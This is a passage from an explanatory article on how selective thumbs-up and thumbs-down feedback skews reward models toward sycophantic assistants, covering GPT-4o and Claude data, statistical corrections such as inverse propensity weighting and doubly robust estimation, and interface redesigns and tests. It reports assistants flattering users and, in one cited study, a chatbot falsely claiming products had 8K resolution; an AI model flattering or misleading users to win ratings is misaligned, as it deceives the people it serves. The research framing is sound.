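An asymmetric form can speed this up. Users who dislike the flattery may stop complaining, and so drop out of the ratings, before they stop using the assistant. The loop can also run the other way. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth could have given up on GPT-5, and the remaining ratings would have come from people who preferred a cooler tone.

A better model also changes what people rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations carry one of the risks in the Claude study and 500 are complaints about broken code. If the next model halves the coding complaints, the same 50 risky conversations rise from 5% of the ratings to 6.7%. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why risky conversations became more common in Claude's ratings.

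The increase also appeared within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift in topics can't explain all of it. It became sharper around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models, but kept rising for months. Users may also have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems, so the data fits a feedback loop but doesn't establish one.

### Taste or interface?

Flattering answers may get good ratings because people enjoy them or because a feedback form discourages complaints. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

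| Evidence | If people enjoy flattery | If a form hides complaints about it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two answers, with no form | Flattering answer tends to win | Flattering answer has no advantage |
| Opinions of people who don't normally click | As favourable as volunteered ratings | Less favourable |
| Return visits | More frequent | No more frequent |
| Ratings after removing the form | Flattery keeps its lead | Flattery loses its lead |

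The history of GPT-4o mostly supports the view that users' taste, more than the feedback form, skews the training data. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and came back more often, and neither result depends on the form shown after a thumbs-down. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on choices between two answers, where picking either one takes the same effort. At Meta, training on heart reactions made an assistant more emotional, and a form that discourages complaints can't change the number of hearts.

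Tests comparing GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, had less one-sided results. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, found that evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 48% to 43%, with the rest undecided. VentureBeat reported on an informal online test in which people chose between the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. A slight majority of those who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5, but this is weak evidence because people chose whether to post. Both tests suggest that tastes are divided, though the models also differ in much more than flattery.

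A few people were strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI decided to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and some protested that newer models lacked its emotional connection, according to Fortune (2026). The feedback form can't explain their loyalty, but such a small group is weak evidence about other users. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users hated HH within days of its release.

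The Claude data is harder to interpret. Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons both open a dialog, so giving either rating probably took similar effort. A dialog could explain why risky conversations were rated higher only if it deterred more complaints about those conversations than about others.

Invented approval rates of 65% for all conversations and 75% for risky ones can illustrate the study's comparison. If satisfaction were the same in both groups, dissatisfied users in risky conversations would have to complain 38% less often to produce that gap. The survey experiments found reductions of 7% to 18%. A reduction of that size, affecting only the risky conversations, would explain between 15% and 41% of the gap in log-odds. The rest would have to come from taste or from differences in how eager people are to click, unrelated to the form.

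Some of the flattery may have causes other than users' taste and the interface. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open models, using three tests. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's largest increase late in training, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreeing with users' opinions, came after preference training had finished.

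These models learned from preference datasets, so the results don't rule out a larger effect from millions of users' clicks. It is also unclear how far the results apply to OpenAI's models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one team found sycophancy in models that had had only their initial training on text, but a later check of OpenAI's models at that stage did not. The same paper cites evidence that preference datasets reward answers that protect a user's self-image, which again suggests that people can favour flattery without a thumbs-down form.

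Users' short-term preferences are therefore the better-supported explanation for what happened to GPT-4o, though a feedback form may have contributed. None of these companies has published ratings from the same assistant with and without a form, or asked a random sample of users who don't leave feedback what they thought. Even side-by-side choices record only what people like when they read an answer. A user who prefers to hear that the rice is safe to eat may think differently the next morning, after the preference has been recorded.

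## Correcting the data after it has been collected

A developer who knows what share of satisfied and dissatisfied users click can correct for selective rating by weighting the clicks. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 700 of them satisfy the user. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer receives 14 thumbs-ups and 12 thumbs-downs, so 54% of the ratings are positive. One in 50 satisfied users clicked, and one in 25 dissatisfied users did, so each thumbs-up should count 50 times and each thumbs-down 25 times. The weighted totals are 700 and 300, which gives the correct figure of 70%.

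Statisticians call this *inverse propensity weighting*, because each rating's weight is 1 divided by its response propensity. They have long used it in surveys and in studies of cause and effect. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommender systems. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}}\frac{\delta_i}{p_i}$$

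where $N$ is the number of answers, rated or not, and $p_i$ is the propensity for answer $i$. The quantity $\delta_i$ is whatever the developer wants to average. It can be 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, or it can be the reward model's loss on that answer. In training, a rating with a propensity of 2% therefore counts twice as much as one with a propensity of 4%. A common variant, called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights instead of $N$.

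### Old weights after a new form

Now the company adds a form that cuts thumbs-downs from 12 to 6. If the developer keeps the old weights, the weighted totals are 700 positive and 150 negative. That puts satisfaction at 700 out of 850, or 82%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The totals add up to 850 instead of 1,000, which should alert the developer. But two errors can cancel out in the sum. If three of the six missing complainers stay silent and the other three click thumbs-up, the weighted totals are 850 and 150, which add up to 1,000, and the estimate is 85%. The developer therefore has to estimate the propensities again after every change to the interface, even when the totals add up correctly.

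### Why clicks can't supply the weights

The thumbs alone don't reveal how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the problem in terms of equations. For each topic, the developer has two counts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but three unknowns: the share of satisfied users, the rate at which they click, and the rate at which dissatisfied users click. The 14 thumbs-ups and 12 thumbs-downs fit equally well with 70% satisfaction and click rates of 2% for satisfied users and 4% for dissatisfied users, or with 50% satisfaction and click rates of 2.8% and 2.4%.

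A small change in which users leave ratings can look like a change in satisfaction. In samples of about 43,000 rated Claude interactions a month, Sharma and colleagues found that 75.7% of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Users may have become slightly less satisfied, but the same drop would have appeared if satisfaction had stayed constant and dissatisfied users had become 13% more likely to leave a rating, relative to satisfied ones.

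Estimating propensities from recorded facts, such as the topic or the device, doesn't solve this, because a form after a thumbs-down mainly changes how a user's opinion of the response affects whether they click.

### Information from outside the clicks

The missing fact can come from a random sample of users whom the developer asks for a rating. Schnabel and colleagues use such a sample to calculate the propensity for each possible rating $r$:

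$$P(\text{click}\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid\text{click})\,P(\text{click})}{P(r)}$$

In the example, 54% of clicks are thumbs-ups, and users click on 2.6% of answers. If the sample shows that 70% of users are satisfied, the propensity for a thumbs-up is 0.54 × 0.026 / 0.70, or 2%. The sample can be small, since 200 responses give a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 70%. But it has to be close to random. If mostly delighted users respond to the prompt, the sample will have the same kind of bias as the clicks.

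The sample alone gives the average satisfaction. The clicks are still useful because there are far more of them, so they can cover kinds of answer that the sample hardly includes. But this works only if the propensities from the sample also hold for each of those kinds.

Using the same propensities for flattering and corrective answers can leave the less satisfying answer ranked first, as the two answers about week-old rice show. The flattering answer satisfied 60% of readers and the corrective one 70%, but the form deterred three-quarters of the complaints about flattery, so their positivity rates were 75% and 54%. A developer with a perfect random sample of both answers' readers would calculate propensities of 2% for satisfied readers and about 2.3% for dissatisfied ones. Weighting the ratings by the inverse of these propensities gives the right average for the two answers together, 65%,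 but the separate estimates are 77% and 57%, so the flattering answer still ranks first. As with the outcome-dependent samples in medicine, one set of weights corrects the constant but not the ranking. To correct the ranking, the developer needs separate propensities for flattering and corrective answers, which requires enough sampled ratings of each.

Annotators can also supply the missing opinions by judging a random sample of all answers, rated or not. This takes no effort from users, but it replaces their opinions with the annotators'. When BlenderBot 3's users rated messages that crowdworkers considered good, they gave more than a third of them a thumbs-down. If propensities were based on the crowdworkers' judgments, all of those clicks would count as mistakes.

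A third source is what users do after reading the answer, such as rephrasing the question, copying the text or typing a complaint. The developer can observe this in every conversation, including those without a click. But this behaviour is ambiguous and incomplete. Programmers at Google typed negative reactions about seven times as often as positive ones, and someone who got a perfect answer may close the window without reacting. Behaviour is therefore more useful for checking whether propensities have changed after a redesign than for calculating them from scratch.

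### The cost in random error

Even correct weights magnify random variation in the clicks. With 1,000 answers, one extra thumbs-up adds 50 satisfied users to the total. If the developer divides by 1,000, the estimate of 70% is typically off by about 18 percentage points, compared with about eight for the self-normalised version. With a million answers, both errors fall below one point, so a large company can estimate its users' overall satisfaction precisely. Training a reward model is harder, because it has to learn about many narrow kinds of answer, each with few clicks.

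*Clipping* limits how much a single rating can count by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 3%, a thumbs-up counts 33 times instead of 50, and the self-normalised estimate becomes 61%, between the raw 54% and the true 70%. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* that clipping reduces random error but introduces systematic error. The systematic error falls on the rarest kind of rating. If a long form means that only one dissatisfied user in 200 complains, clipping mainly reduces the weight of complaints, which brings back part of the skew the weights were meant to remove.

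*Doubly robust estimation* starts from a guess about every answer and uses the ratings only to correct the guess:

$$\hat R_{DR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\delta_i+\frac{o_i(\delta_i-\hat\delta_i)}{p_i}\right]$$

Here $\hat\delta_i$ is the guess, and $o_i$ is 1 if the user rated the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose we guess that each of the 1,000 answers has a 60% chance of satisfying the user, which gives 600 satisfied users. Each thumbs-up adds 0.4 × 50 = 20, for a total of 280, and each thumbs-down subtracts 0.6 × 25 = 15, for a total of 180. The result is 600 + 280 − 180 = 700, which is correct even though the guess was wrong. The typical error is about nine points, half that of the basic method, because each click now moves the total by 20 or 15 instead of 50.

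The name refers to the estimate's two chances of being right, since it is accurate if either the propensities or the guesses are. But *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) specifies that one of the two has to be accurate for every individual case. Suppose the guess is 70% for every answer, which is right on average, and the developer keeps using the old propensities after the form has halved the complaints. The estimate is then 80.5% instead of 70%. With the old propensities, it would be accurate only if the guess were right for each user.

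Such guesses are hard to get, because the model that makes them usually learns from the rated answers and must extrapolate to the unrated ones. If a form has removed complaints from the training data, the guesses will be too favourable as well, and both chances of a correct estimate will be lost. Li and colleagues also show that very small propensities can make the errors of both inverse weighting and doubly robust estimation arbitrarily large. To prevent this, they choose propensities that satisfy an extra balancing condition and then self-normalise, so that no single rating can have a weight above 1.

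### Tests on songs, films and coats

Schnabel and colleagues first tested inverse weighting on a table of film ratings in which they knew every rating, because they had used a model to fill in the missing ones. They revealed about 5% of the table, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four or a five, and used the revealed ratings to judge two flawed sets of predictions. One set wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other to some four-star films.

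| Average error | Five stars for one-star films | Five stars for four-star films |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Estimated without weights | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Estimated with weights | 0.102 | 0.026 |

Without weights, the worse predictions looked far better because most of the one-star ratings that would have revealed their errors were missing. A reward model could pass a test for the same reason if the feedback form had removed complaints from the clicks used to test it.

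They then trained models on the song ratings that Yahoo's listeners had volunteered and tested them on the randomly assigned songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. They calculated the propensities from 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700. In a second experiment, 290 online workers looked for a coat in a simulated shop, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. This time the team estimated propensities from facts about the workers and the coats instead of a random sample, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

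The random sample mattered a great deal. Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, repeated the Yahoo test with several ways of estimating the propensities. The error was 1.91 without correction and 1.06 when the propensities were estimated with a random sample. Four methods that used only the volunteered ratings had errors from 1.71 to 1.98, and three of them did worse than no correction. The choice of method made less difference on the coat data because the volunteered and random ratings were more alike.

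Schnabel and colleagues had reported that correcting with even poorly estimated propensities works better than not correcting. But in their simulation, the chance of seeing a rating depended only on the rating, as their formula assumes, and they made the estimates worse only by shrinking the random sample. Saito tested formulas that made wrong assumptions about what that chance depends on. A developer who uses the topic and the device to guess how a feedback form affects complaints is closer to Saito's case.

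Saito's own method avoids weighting in the last step. Two models predict ratings for songs that people haven't rated, and a third learns from the predictions where the two nearly match. This reduced the error from 1.91 to 1.45 without a random sample, roughly half the improvement that the sample made possible. But two models trained on the same skewed ratings can make the same mistake.

More recent work on recommender systems also deals with inaccurate propensities. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito, 2025) found that a standard formula, which bases an item's propensity on its popularity, penalises popular items too heavily and makes the system worse at recommending them. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, which sets limits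 on how wrong the propensities might be and trains the model for the worst case within those limits. A developer can do something similar by hand. If the form has lowered the propensity for a thumbs-down from 4% to somewhere between 2% and 4%, the 14 thumbs-ups and 6 thumbs-downs imply satisfaction of between 70% and 82%.

### Corrections for feedback on language models

Morandi and Viswanathan tested corrections on simulated clicks. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 had scored each answer, and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfaction. Their simulated users clicked honestly, but on some topics dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

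| Estimate | Satisfied users |
|---|---|
| Truth | 62.5% |
| Raw clicks | 26% |
| Clicks reweighted by topic | 38% |
| With assumptions about click rates | 55% (range 38% to 72%) |

The successful version assumed that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. In 50 runs of the simulation, its range always included the true value but was typically 40 percentage points wide.

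The test favored the method, because satisfied users in the simulation also clicked 7% of the time on average. When satisfied and dissatisfied simulated users were equally likely to click, the correction was off by 12.5 points and the raw clicks by only 2.5. A form that discourages complaints could create this situation, or make dissatisfied users less likely to click than satisfied ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies set the assumptions from their own click counts by supposing that about half of users are satisfied. They argue that this isn't circular, because the assumptions allow for a wide range of click rates. But with 14 thumbs-ups and 12 thumbs-downs, their shortcut gives click rates of 2.8% and 2.4%, which imply that half of users are satisfied. Nothing in the clicks could move the estimate back to 70%. Morandi and Viswanathan do say that the assumptions carry over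 to new models only while the feedback interface stays the same.

Wang and colleagues also tried several standard corrections on data from their simulated users, who left only positive signals. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained on the three datasets.

| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% | 55% |
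| Inverse weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| Doubly robust | 10% | 23% | 50% |
| Stabilised doubly robust (Li and colleagues) | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 31% | 52% | 79% |

The two textbook methods did harm about as often as they helped. They require data on what each rater thought, and here they had to count every silent user as dissatisfied, an error that weighting cannot correct. The method by Wang and colleagues avoids this error. Compared with using uncorrected scores, it also improved the trained assistant's results on two further safety tests, from 0.90 to 0.97 on StrongReject and from 0.77 to 0.88 on WildGuardMix.

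The problem of identification remains despite these results. If 2% of users copy an answer, 80% may have liked it and 2.5% of those copied it, or 50% may have liked it and 4% of those copied it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already distinguished these cases. In the simulation, users' readiness to act depended on their opinion of the answer and not on the kind of answer, so the experiment didn't test the method's motivating example, in which people copy good factual answers but not good conversation.

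*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term "doubly robust", but for a different protection. Its training method tolerates an error either in the model of how people choose between answers or in the estimate of how the original assistant behaved. It doesn't deal with missing ratings.

#### Correcting false thumbs-ups

Weighting assumes that people who click are honest. If some dissatisfied users click thumbs-up to avoid a form, the developer has to correct the labels themselves. *CleanRM* (2026) does this with a small number of reliable labels. It replaces each recorded label $r$ with

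$$\hat r=\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that a positive opinion ends up as a negative label and $\nu$ the chance of the reverse. Suppose three of the 12 complainers click thumbs-up instead, so the developer receives 17 thumbs-ups and 9 thumbs-downs, or 65% approval. Then $\nu$ is 0.25 and $\mu$ is 0. Each thumbs-up still counts as 1, but each thumbs-down counts as −1/3. The corrected sum is 14 out of 26, or 54%.

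This is what the positivity rate would have been if everyone who clicked had done so honestly. It still differs from the true 70% because the correction doesn't account for silent users, so the developer would still have to apply the weights. *CleanRM* estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ separately for each example by matching the corrected labels to reliable labels on similar text. In principle, it could therefore detect that false thumbs-ups are more common on flattering answers, if there are enough reliable labels for such answers.

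### Simpler remedies

Developers can also limit the damage without estimating propensities. The table compares how these remedies and the statistical ones address the effects of an asymmetric interface.

| Remedy | Missing complaints | False thumbs-ups | Unexplained praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting, doubly robust estimation | Corrects them if the propensities fit each kind of answer | No effect | No effect |
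| Correcting labels | No effect | Corrects them if the reliable labels are representative | No effect |
| Dropping unreliable raters | No effect, or makes them worse | Removes them if few people give them | No effect |
| Balancing ratings by task | Corrects differences between tasks | Corrects differences between tasks | Stops the model from mistaking the task for the reason |
| Limiting the weight of clicks | Reduces their influence | Reduces their influence | Reduces its influence |
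| Adding annotators' labels | Dilutes the skew | Dilutes the skew | Helps if annotators give reasons |

BlenderBot 3's reward model improved slightly when its training data excluded users whose clicks disagreed with a model trained on other people's clicks. This check becomes riskier once a feedback form has removed most complaints. A model trained on the remaining clicks will predict a thumbs-up almost everywhere, so the few users who still complain will look unreliable, and the developer may delete the complaints that are hardest to replace.

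Balancing means weighting the clicks so that every task has the same ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs. A reward model can then no longer predict clicks just by recognising the task, which was one of the shortcuts that worried the team behind Meta's AI characters. But balancing also erases real differences between tasks. If users like 90% of coding answers and 50% of travel plans, both will look equally good afterwards. This does no harm when a developer is comparing answers to the same question, but it misleads a developer who wants to know which task needs work. Balancing also leaves the flattering rice answer ahead of the corrective one, as the weights in KTO do, because both answers belong to the same task.

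Limiting the weight of user signals protects the assistant only where another reward favors a different answer. In the earlier example with two rewards, the flattering answer won only if the thumbs reward had a weight above 0.5. If the primary reward had scored both answers equally, the flattering answer would have won at any weight above zero. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested was nearly neutral about risky answers, so even a small weight on thumbs might have changed which answer won. Meta's team set a stricter limit for its AI characters by using predicted clicks only to select training examples. A low weight also discards some of the accurate information in the clicks.

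Adding annotators' labels to the clicks is the most direct remedy, but it can require many labels. The two rice answers have 420 clicks in total. If annotators, like readers, approved of the flattering answer 60% of the time and the corrective one 70%, the developer would need more than 440 labels for each answer, over twice as many labels as clicks, to rank the corrective one first in the combined data. The developer could instead use the labels to estimate a separate propensity for each answer, which would correct the ranking without requiring more labels than clicks. But with only 100 labels for each answer, the margin of error on each approval rate would be almost ten percentage points, about as large as the difference between the answers.

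## Redesigning the interface and testing the change

Skewed click data is hard to correct afterwards because the developer doesn't know what users who gave no feedback thought. A different interface can collect some of that information, and a company can test it on some users before releasing it to everyone.

### The same question after either thumb

One option is to ask the same optional question after a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Users then can't avoid the question by choosing the other button, and the developer also learns what people liked about the answer about rice.

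In its viewer surveys, YouTube asks people to rate a video from one to five stars and to give reasons for both low and high ratings. YouTube says it asks viewers who give one or two stars why they rated the video so low, and asks viewers who give four or five stars about, for example, whether it was inspirational or meaningful. It mentions no such question after three stars, so a viewer in a hurry may have a reason to choose three. The company doesn't publish response rates or compare this survey with one that asks only about low scores, so we can't tell whether asking about both makes the ratings more accurate.

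Asking the same follow-up question after both buttons can still skew the data if it deters one group more than the other. Suppose 200 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied readers would click without a follow-up question. If the question deters half of the satisfied readers, who have little to add, and a quarter of the dissatisfied ones, the developer receives 100 thumbs-ups and 150 thumbs-downs. The positivity rate falls from 50% to 40%, so the new design understates satisfaction with the answer.

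A lighter version asks for a reason after one rating in ten, chosen at random with the same probability for thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Most ratings then take a single tap, and the people who get the question are a fair sample of everyone who clicked. Users also have less of a pattern to learn. In the survey experiments by Kreuter and colleagues, changes of topic stopped people from noticing that some answers led to extra questions. An unpredictable question might work similarly, though the experiments didn't test one. But few people would explain their ratings. The Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues gave only about 200 ratings in nine weeks, which would have led to about 20 questions.

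Developers can also ask for reasons at the end of a session, so that people finish rating before they see the follow-up questions, as in the grouped survey format. SAP allows a rating panel to appear when an AI task is complete, and recommends a menu option for people who want to give feedback later. But a conversation with an assistant often has no obvious end, and someone who has closed the window can't explain what annoyed them.

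Some products ask for one rating of the whole session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" The survey collects only the rating, not the conversation. This protects users' privacy, and the ratings may show whether satisfaction is changing, but Anthropic can't use them to train a reward model without the answers they refer to.

### From stars to thumbs

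YouTube and Netflix both replaced five-star ratings with thumbs. In 2009, YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars. The company concluded that people rated videos they loved and ignored the rest, and asked users whether thumbs would work better. eWeek reported that thumbs would replace the stars by 31 March 2010.

Thumbs made rating simpler but gave indifferent viewers no more reason to rate. YouTube later began surveying viewers about which videos were worth their time. It trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. It tests the model on held-back answers, but this can't reveal errors in its predictions for people who ignore surveys.

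Netflix replaced stars with thumbs in 2017 after more than a year of testing. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members misunderstood the stars, which on shopping sites count towards a public average. Members understood that thumbs taught the system about their own tastes. Quartz adds that some people had given high ratings to titles they aspired to watch but spent their evenings watching sitcoms. Thumbs matched what they played more closely than stars did.

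People also rated more often. Netflix reports a 200% increase in a test. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) says the test covered hundreds of thousands of users. A 200% increase would mean three times as many ratings, but a former product manager quoted in *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings* (What's on Netflix) says there were twice as many. With either figure, it seems that small changes to a rating screen can have large effects. It's unclear how much of the increase came from having fewer options, because the thumbs also changed what people thought they were rating. Netflix doesn't report whether the additional ratings were mostly positive or negative.

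A thumbs-down on Netflix also benefits the person who clicks it, since the title disappears from their homepage. An assistant could offer a similar reward by immediately rewriting any answer that gets a thumbs-down. More dissatisfied users might then click, but so might people who found the answer acceptable and were curious to see another.

Netflix later decided that two options were too few and added a second, stronger thumbs-up for things people love, but no stronger thumbs-down (*Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*). Netflix therefore records more detail about praise than about criticism, while an assistant that asks for reasons only after a thumbs-down records more detail about criticism.

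### Asking people who wouldn't have rated

None of these changes reveals what silent users think. To learn that, a developer can pick answers at random and ask the people who received them for a rating.

Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, analysed 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Customers who wrote a review after an email request gave an average of 4.3 stars, while those who wrote one unprompted gave 3.88. As a product collected more reviews, its unprompted ratings fell by about a quarter of a star over 20 reviews, while its prompted ratings stayed level.

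When retailers began sending the emails, the average rating rose from 3.8 to 4.1 within three months. The emails seem to have reached people who would otherwise have stayed silent, rather than redirecting people who would have written a review anyway. Unprompted reviews did fall from about 30 a day to 19, but the researchers found a similar decline in the same months of the previous year, and the average unprompted rating hardly changed.

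The comparison doesn't show that 4.3 was the right average. Everyone who received an email had bought the product, while almost none of the unprompted reviewers had a "Verified Buyer" label. Unprompted reviewers also saw other people's ratings before giving their own. The published version of the study, *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse, 2017), recommends inviting a random sample of buyers and hiding existing reviews from them while they write.

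A hotel group came closer to a proper experiment. It sent guests a private satisfaction survey, then asked a random quarter of those who completed it to post a public review as well, whatever score they had given. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, compared the private scores of 389,789 guests with their decisions to post. The coefficients of Karaman's statistical model imply these chances:

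| Private score out of 10 | Chance of posting without a request | Chance of posting after a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request, the unhappiest guests were more than twice as likely to post as the happiest ones. With a request, the two groups were about equally likely to post, though guests with moderate opinions still posted less often. The requests also reduced the difference between the reviewers' private scores and those of all survey takers from 0.078 to 0.016, on a measure where 0 means no difference.

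An assistant probably couldn't match these response rates. The guests had just completed one survey, which may have made them more willing to accept a second request. They were also an unusual group, since only about 2% of the people who received the survey filled it in.

Requests didn't make the average public rating more accurate, because unprompted reviewers often changed their scores when they posted. Among guests who had privately given 2 out of 10, 40% of the unprompted reviewers posted more than one star, compared with 4% of those who had received a request. Karaman attributes these changes partly to the ratings shown on the website, which drew people towards the existing average. Assistants don't show other users' ratings, so they shouldn't have this problem.

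#### Google Play's rule against screening

A company can also make ratings less representative by choosing whom to ask. Pendo's *Launch an app store rating request for iOS and Android* suggests polling an app's users first, then asking the happy ones to rate it in the store. If 700 of 1,000 users are happy and the company asks only them, nearly all the new ratings will be positive.

Google prohibits apps from asking questions before or during its rating request, including "Do you like the app?" The Android Developers Blog (2020) explains that the request stands alone because the best feedback is "honest and unbiased". But Google lets developers choose when to show the request, so an app can ask just after something has gone well. One developer quoted in the same post reported four times as many five-star ratings after adopting the request, which could reflect good timing or more ratings of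 every kind. A company that makes an AI assistant should randomly choose both which users to ask for feedback and when to ask them.

### Separate questions and side-by-side choices

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can reflect several different opinions. In *Suggestion for Improving Thumbs-Up/Thumbs-Down Feedback System*, a ChatGPT user notes that a thumbs-down can mean that the answer is bad, or that the answer is fine but the user doesn't want the next step it proposes. The user suggests separate buttons for the two. Someone replied in the thread, promising to pass on the idea but giving no timeline.

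Developers could similarly ask "Was it correct?" and "Did you like it?" separately. A reward model could then learn that someone liked a friendly answer but didn't think it was correct. To save time, the assistant could ask each person one of the two questions at random.

But users can report only whether they believe an answer is correct. A user who is relieved to hear that week-old rice is safe may answer yes to both questions. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a longer version, in which a chatbot interviews people about another chatbot they have just used. The interviewer asks separately whether the other chatbot understood them, met their needs and gave factual information. In one example, the user called the information factual, but the interview doesn't show whether they had checked it. The question about correctness is most useful when users can test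 the answer themselves, for instance by running code, whereas the developer needs an expert to judge answers about food safety.

When users choose between two answers shown side by side, picking either one takes the same effort, and a generous mood doesn't favor one over the other. The position of the answers might still matter, so *ExPerT* (2026) displayed them in random left-right order. It also didn't tell participants which system had written each answer. With this method, the company has to generate two answers and the user has to read both. One answer also wins even when both are wrong. The history of GPT-4o suggests that side-by-side choices don't protect against flattery that people enjoy.

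### Ratings once the outcome is known

Someone who gets bad advice may be satisfied until they follow it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 200 participants and a shopping chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products' hidden features. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether the product met the requirement.

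Half of the participants used a model trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after the outcome. Another language model had simulated the feedback for both.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

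The two models' first ratings are nearly the same. A company that relied on those ratings might have released the model whose customers mostly regretted their purchases. In an example from the study, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely described two products as having 8K resolution, while the other correctly reported that none did.

Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Exaggeration doesn't change whether a television suits the buyer, so it doesn't improve a rating given after the buyer knows the outcome.

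Participants in the experiment learned the outcome within minutes, but an assistant's users may need days or months, and those who regret its advice may never return to rate it. Many questions also have no clear outcome. Participants who didn't buy anything received no new information before the second rating, so their second ratings wouldn't expose a chatbot that talked people out of good purchases. Similarly, if an assistant told people to throw out safe rice, they would never find out that it had been safe, so later ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake.

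After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it says it cares more about whether people have done what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. OpenAI could measure this by asking a random sample of returning users whether earlier advice had worked, but neither statement describes such a question.

### A randomised test

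The studies of hotels and shops can't show how a form affects the ratings people give an assistant. *Feedback by Design* (2026) tested a redesigned assistant called FeedbackGPT with 20 people, who each used it and ChatGPT for a writing task during a one-hour session. A study like this can show how easy people find it to give feedback in each interface, but it can't measure how often they give no feedback in everyday use.

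A company could measure that by randomly assigning users to five versions of the buttons:

| Version | After a thumbs-up | After a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Complaints only | Nothing | Optional question |
| Praise only | Optional question | Nothing |
| Both | Optional question | Optional question |
| Random | Optional question, one time in ten | Optional question, one time in ten |

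Cloudscape recommends the "Complaints only" version. Few companies would want to question only satisfied users, but testing that version would show whether a question deters praise as much as criticism. Every version should count the first tap immediately, so that the test measures the effect of the question and not of discarded ratings.

The company should count thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and unrated answers separately. Suppose that 1,000 answers get 20 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs when the interface asks no follow-up questions. If adding a question after each thumbs-down changes the counts to 20 thumbs-ups and 18 thumbs-downs, two people have probably stopped rating. If the counts become 22 and 18, two people have probably switched to thumbs-up. The positivity rate rises in both cases, to 53% and 55%, so the company can't tell from the rate alone which change occurred.

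The same model writes the answers for every group, so differences in clicking come from the buttons. Annotators who don't know which version a user had should also judge a random sample of rated and unrated answers. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, extra work discouraged both justified and mistaken complaints, and the annotators' judgements would show which kind a form mainly prevents.

The test should run for weeks and include new users, who don't yet know what happens after they click each thumb. If the groups rate similarly at first and then diverge, people are probably learning to avoid the follow-up question. The company has to keep everyone in the comparison, including those who stop rating, or it will exclude the people the form has deterred.

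This is also why each user should keep the same version throughout the test. If the company assigned versions answer by answer, someone who saw the form once might avoid the thumbs-down on later answers, even those with no form. That would make the two versions' effects look more alike than they are.

#### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in thumbs-downs from 2.0% to 1.8% of answers. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of answers needed in each group is

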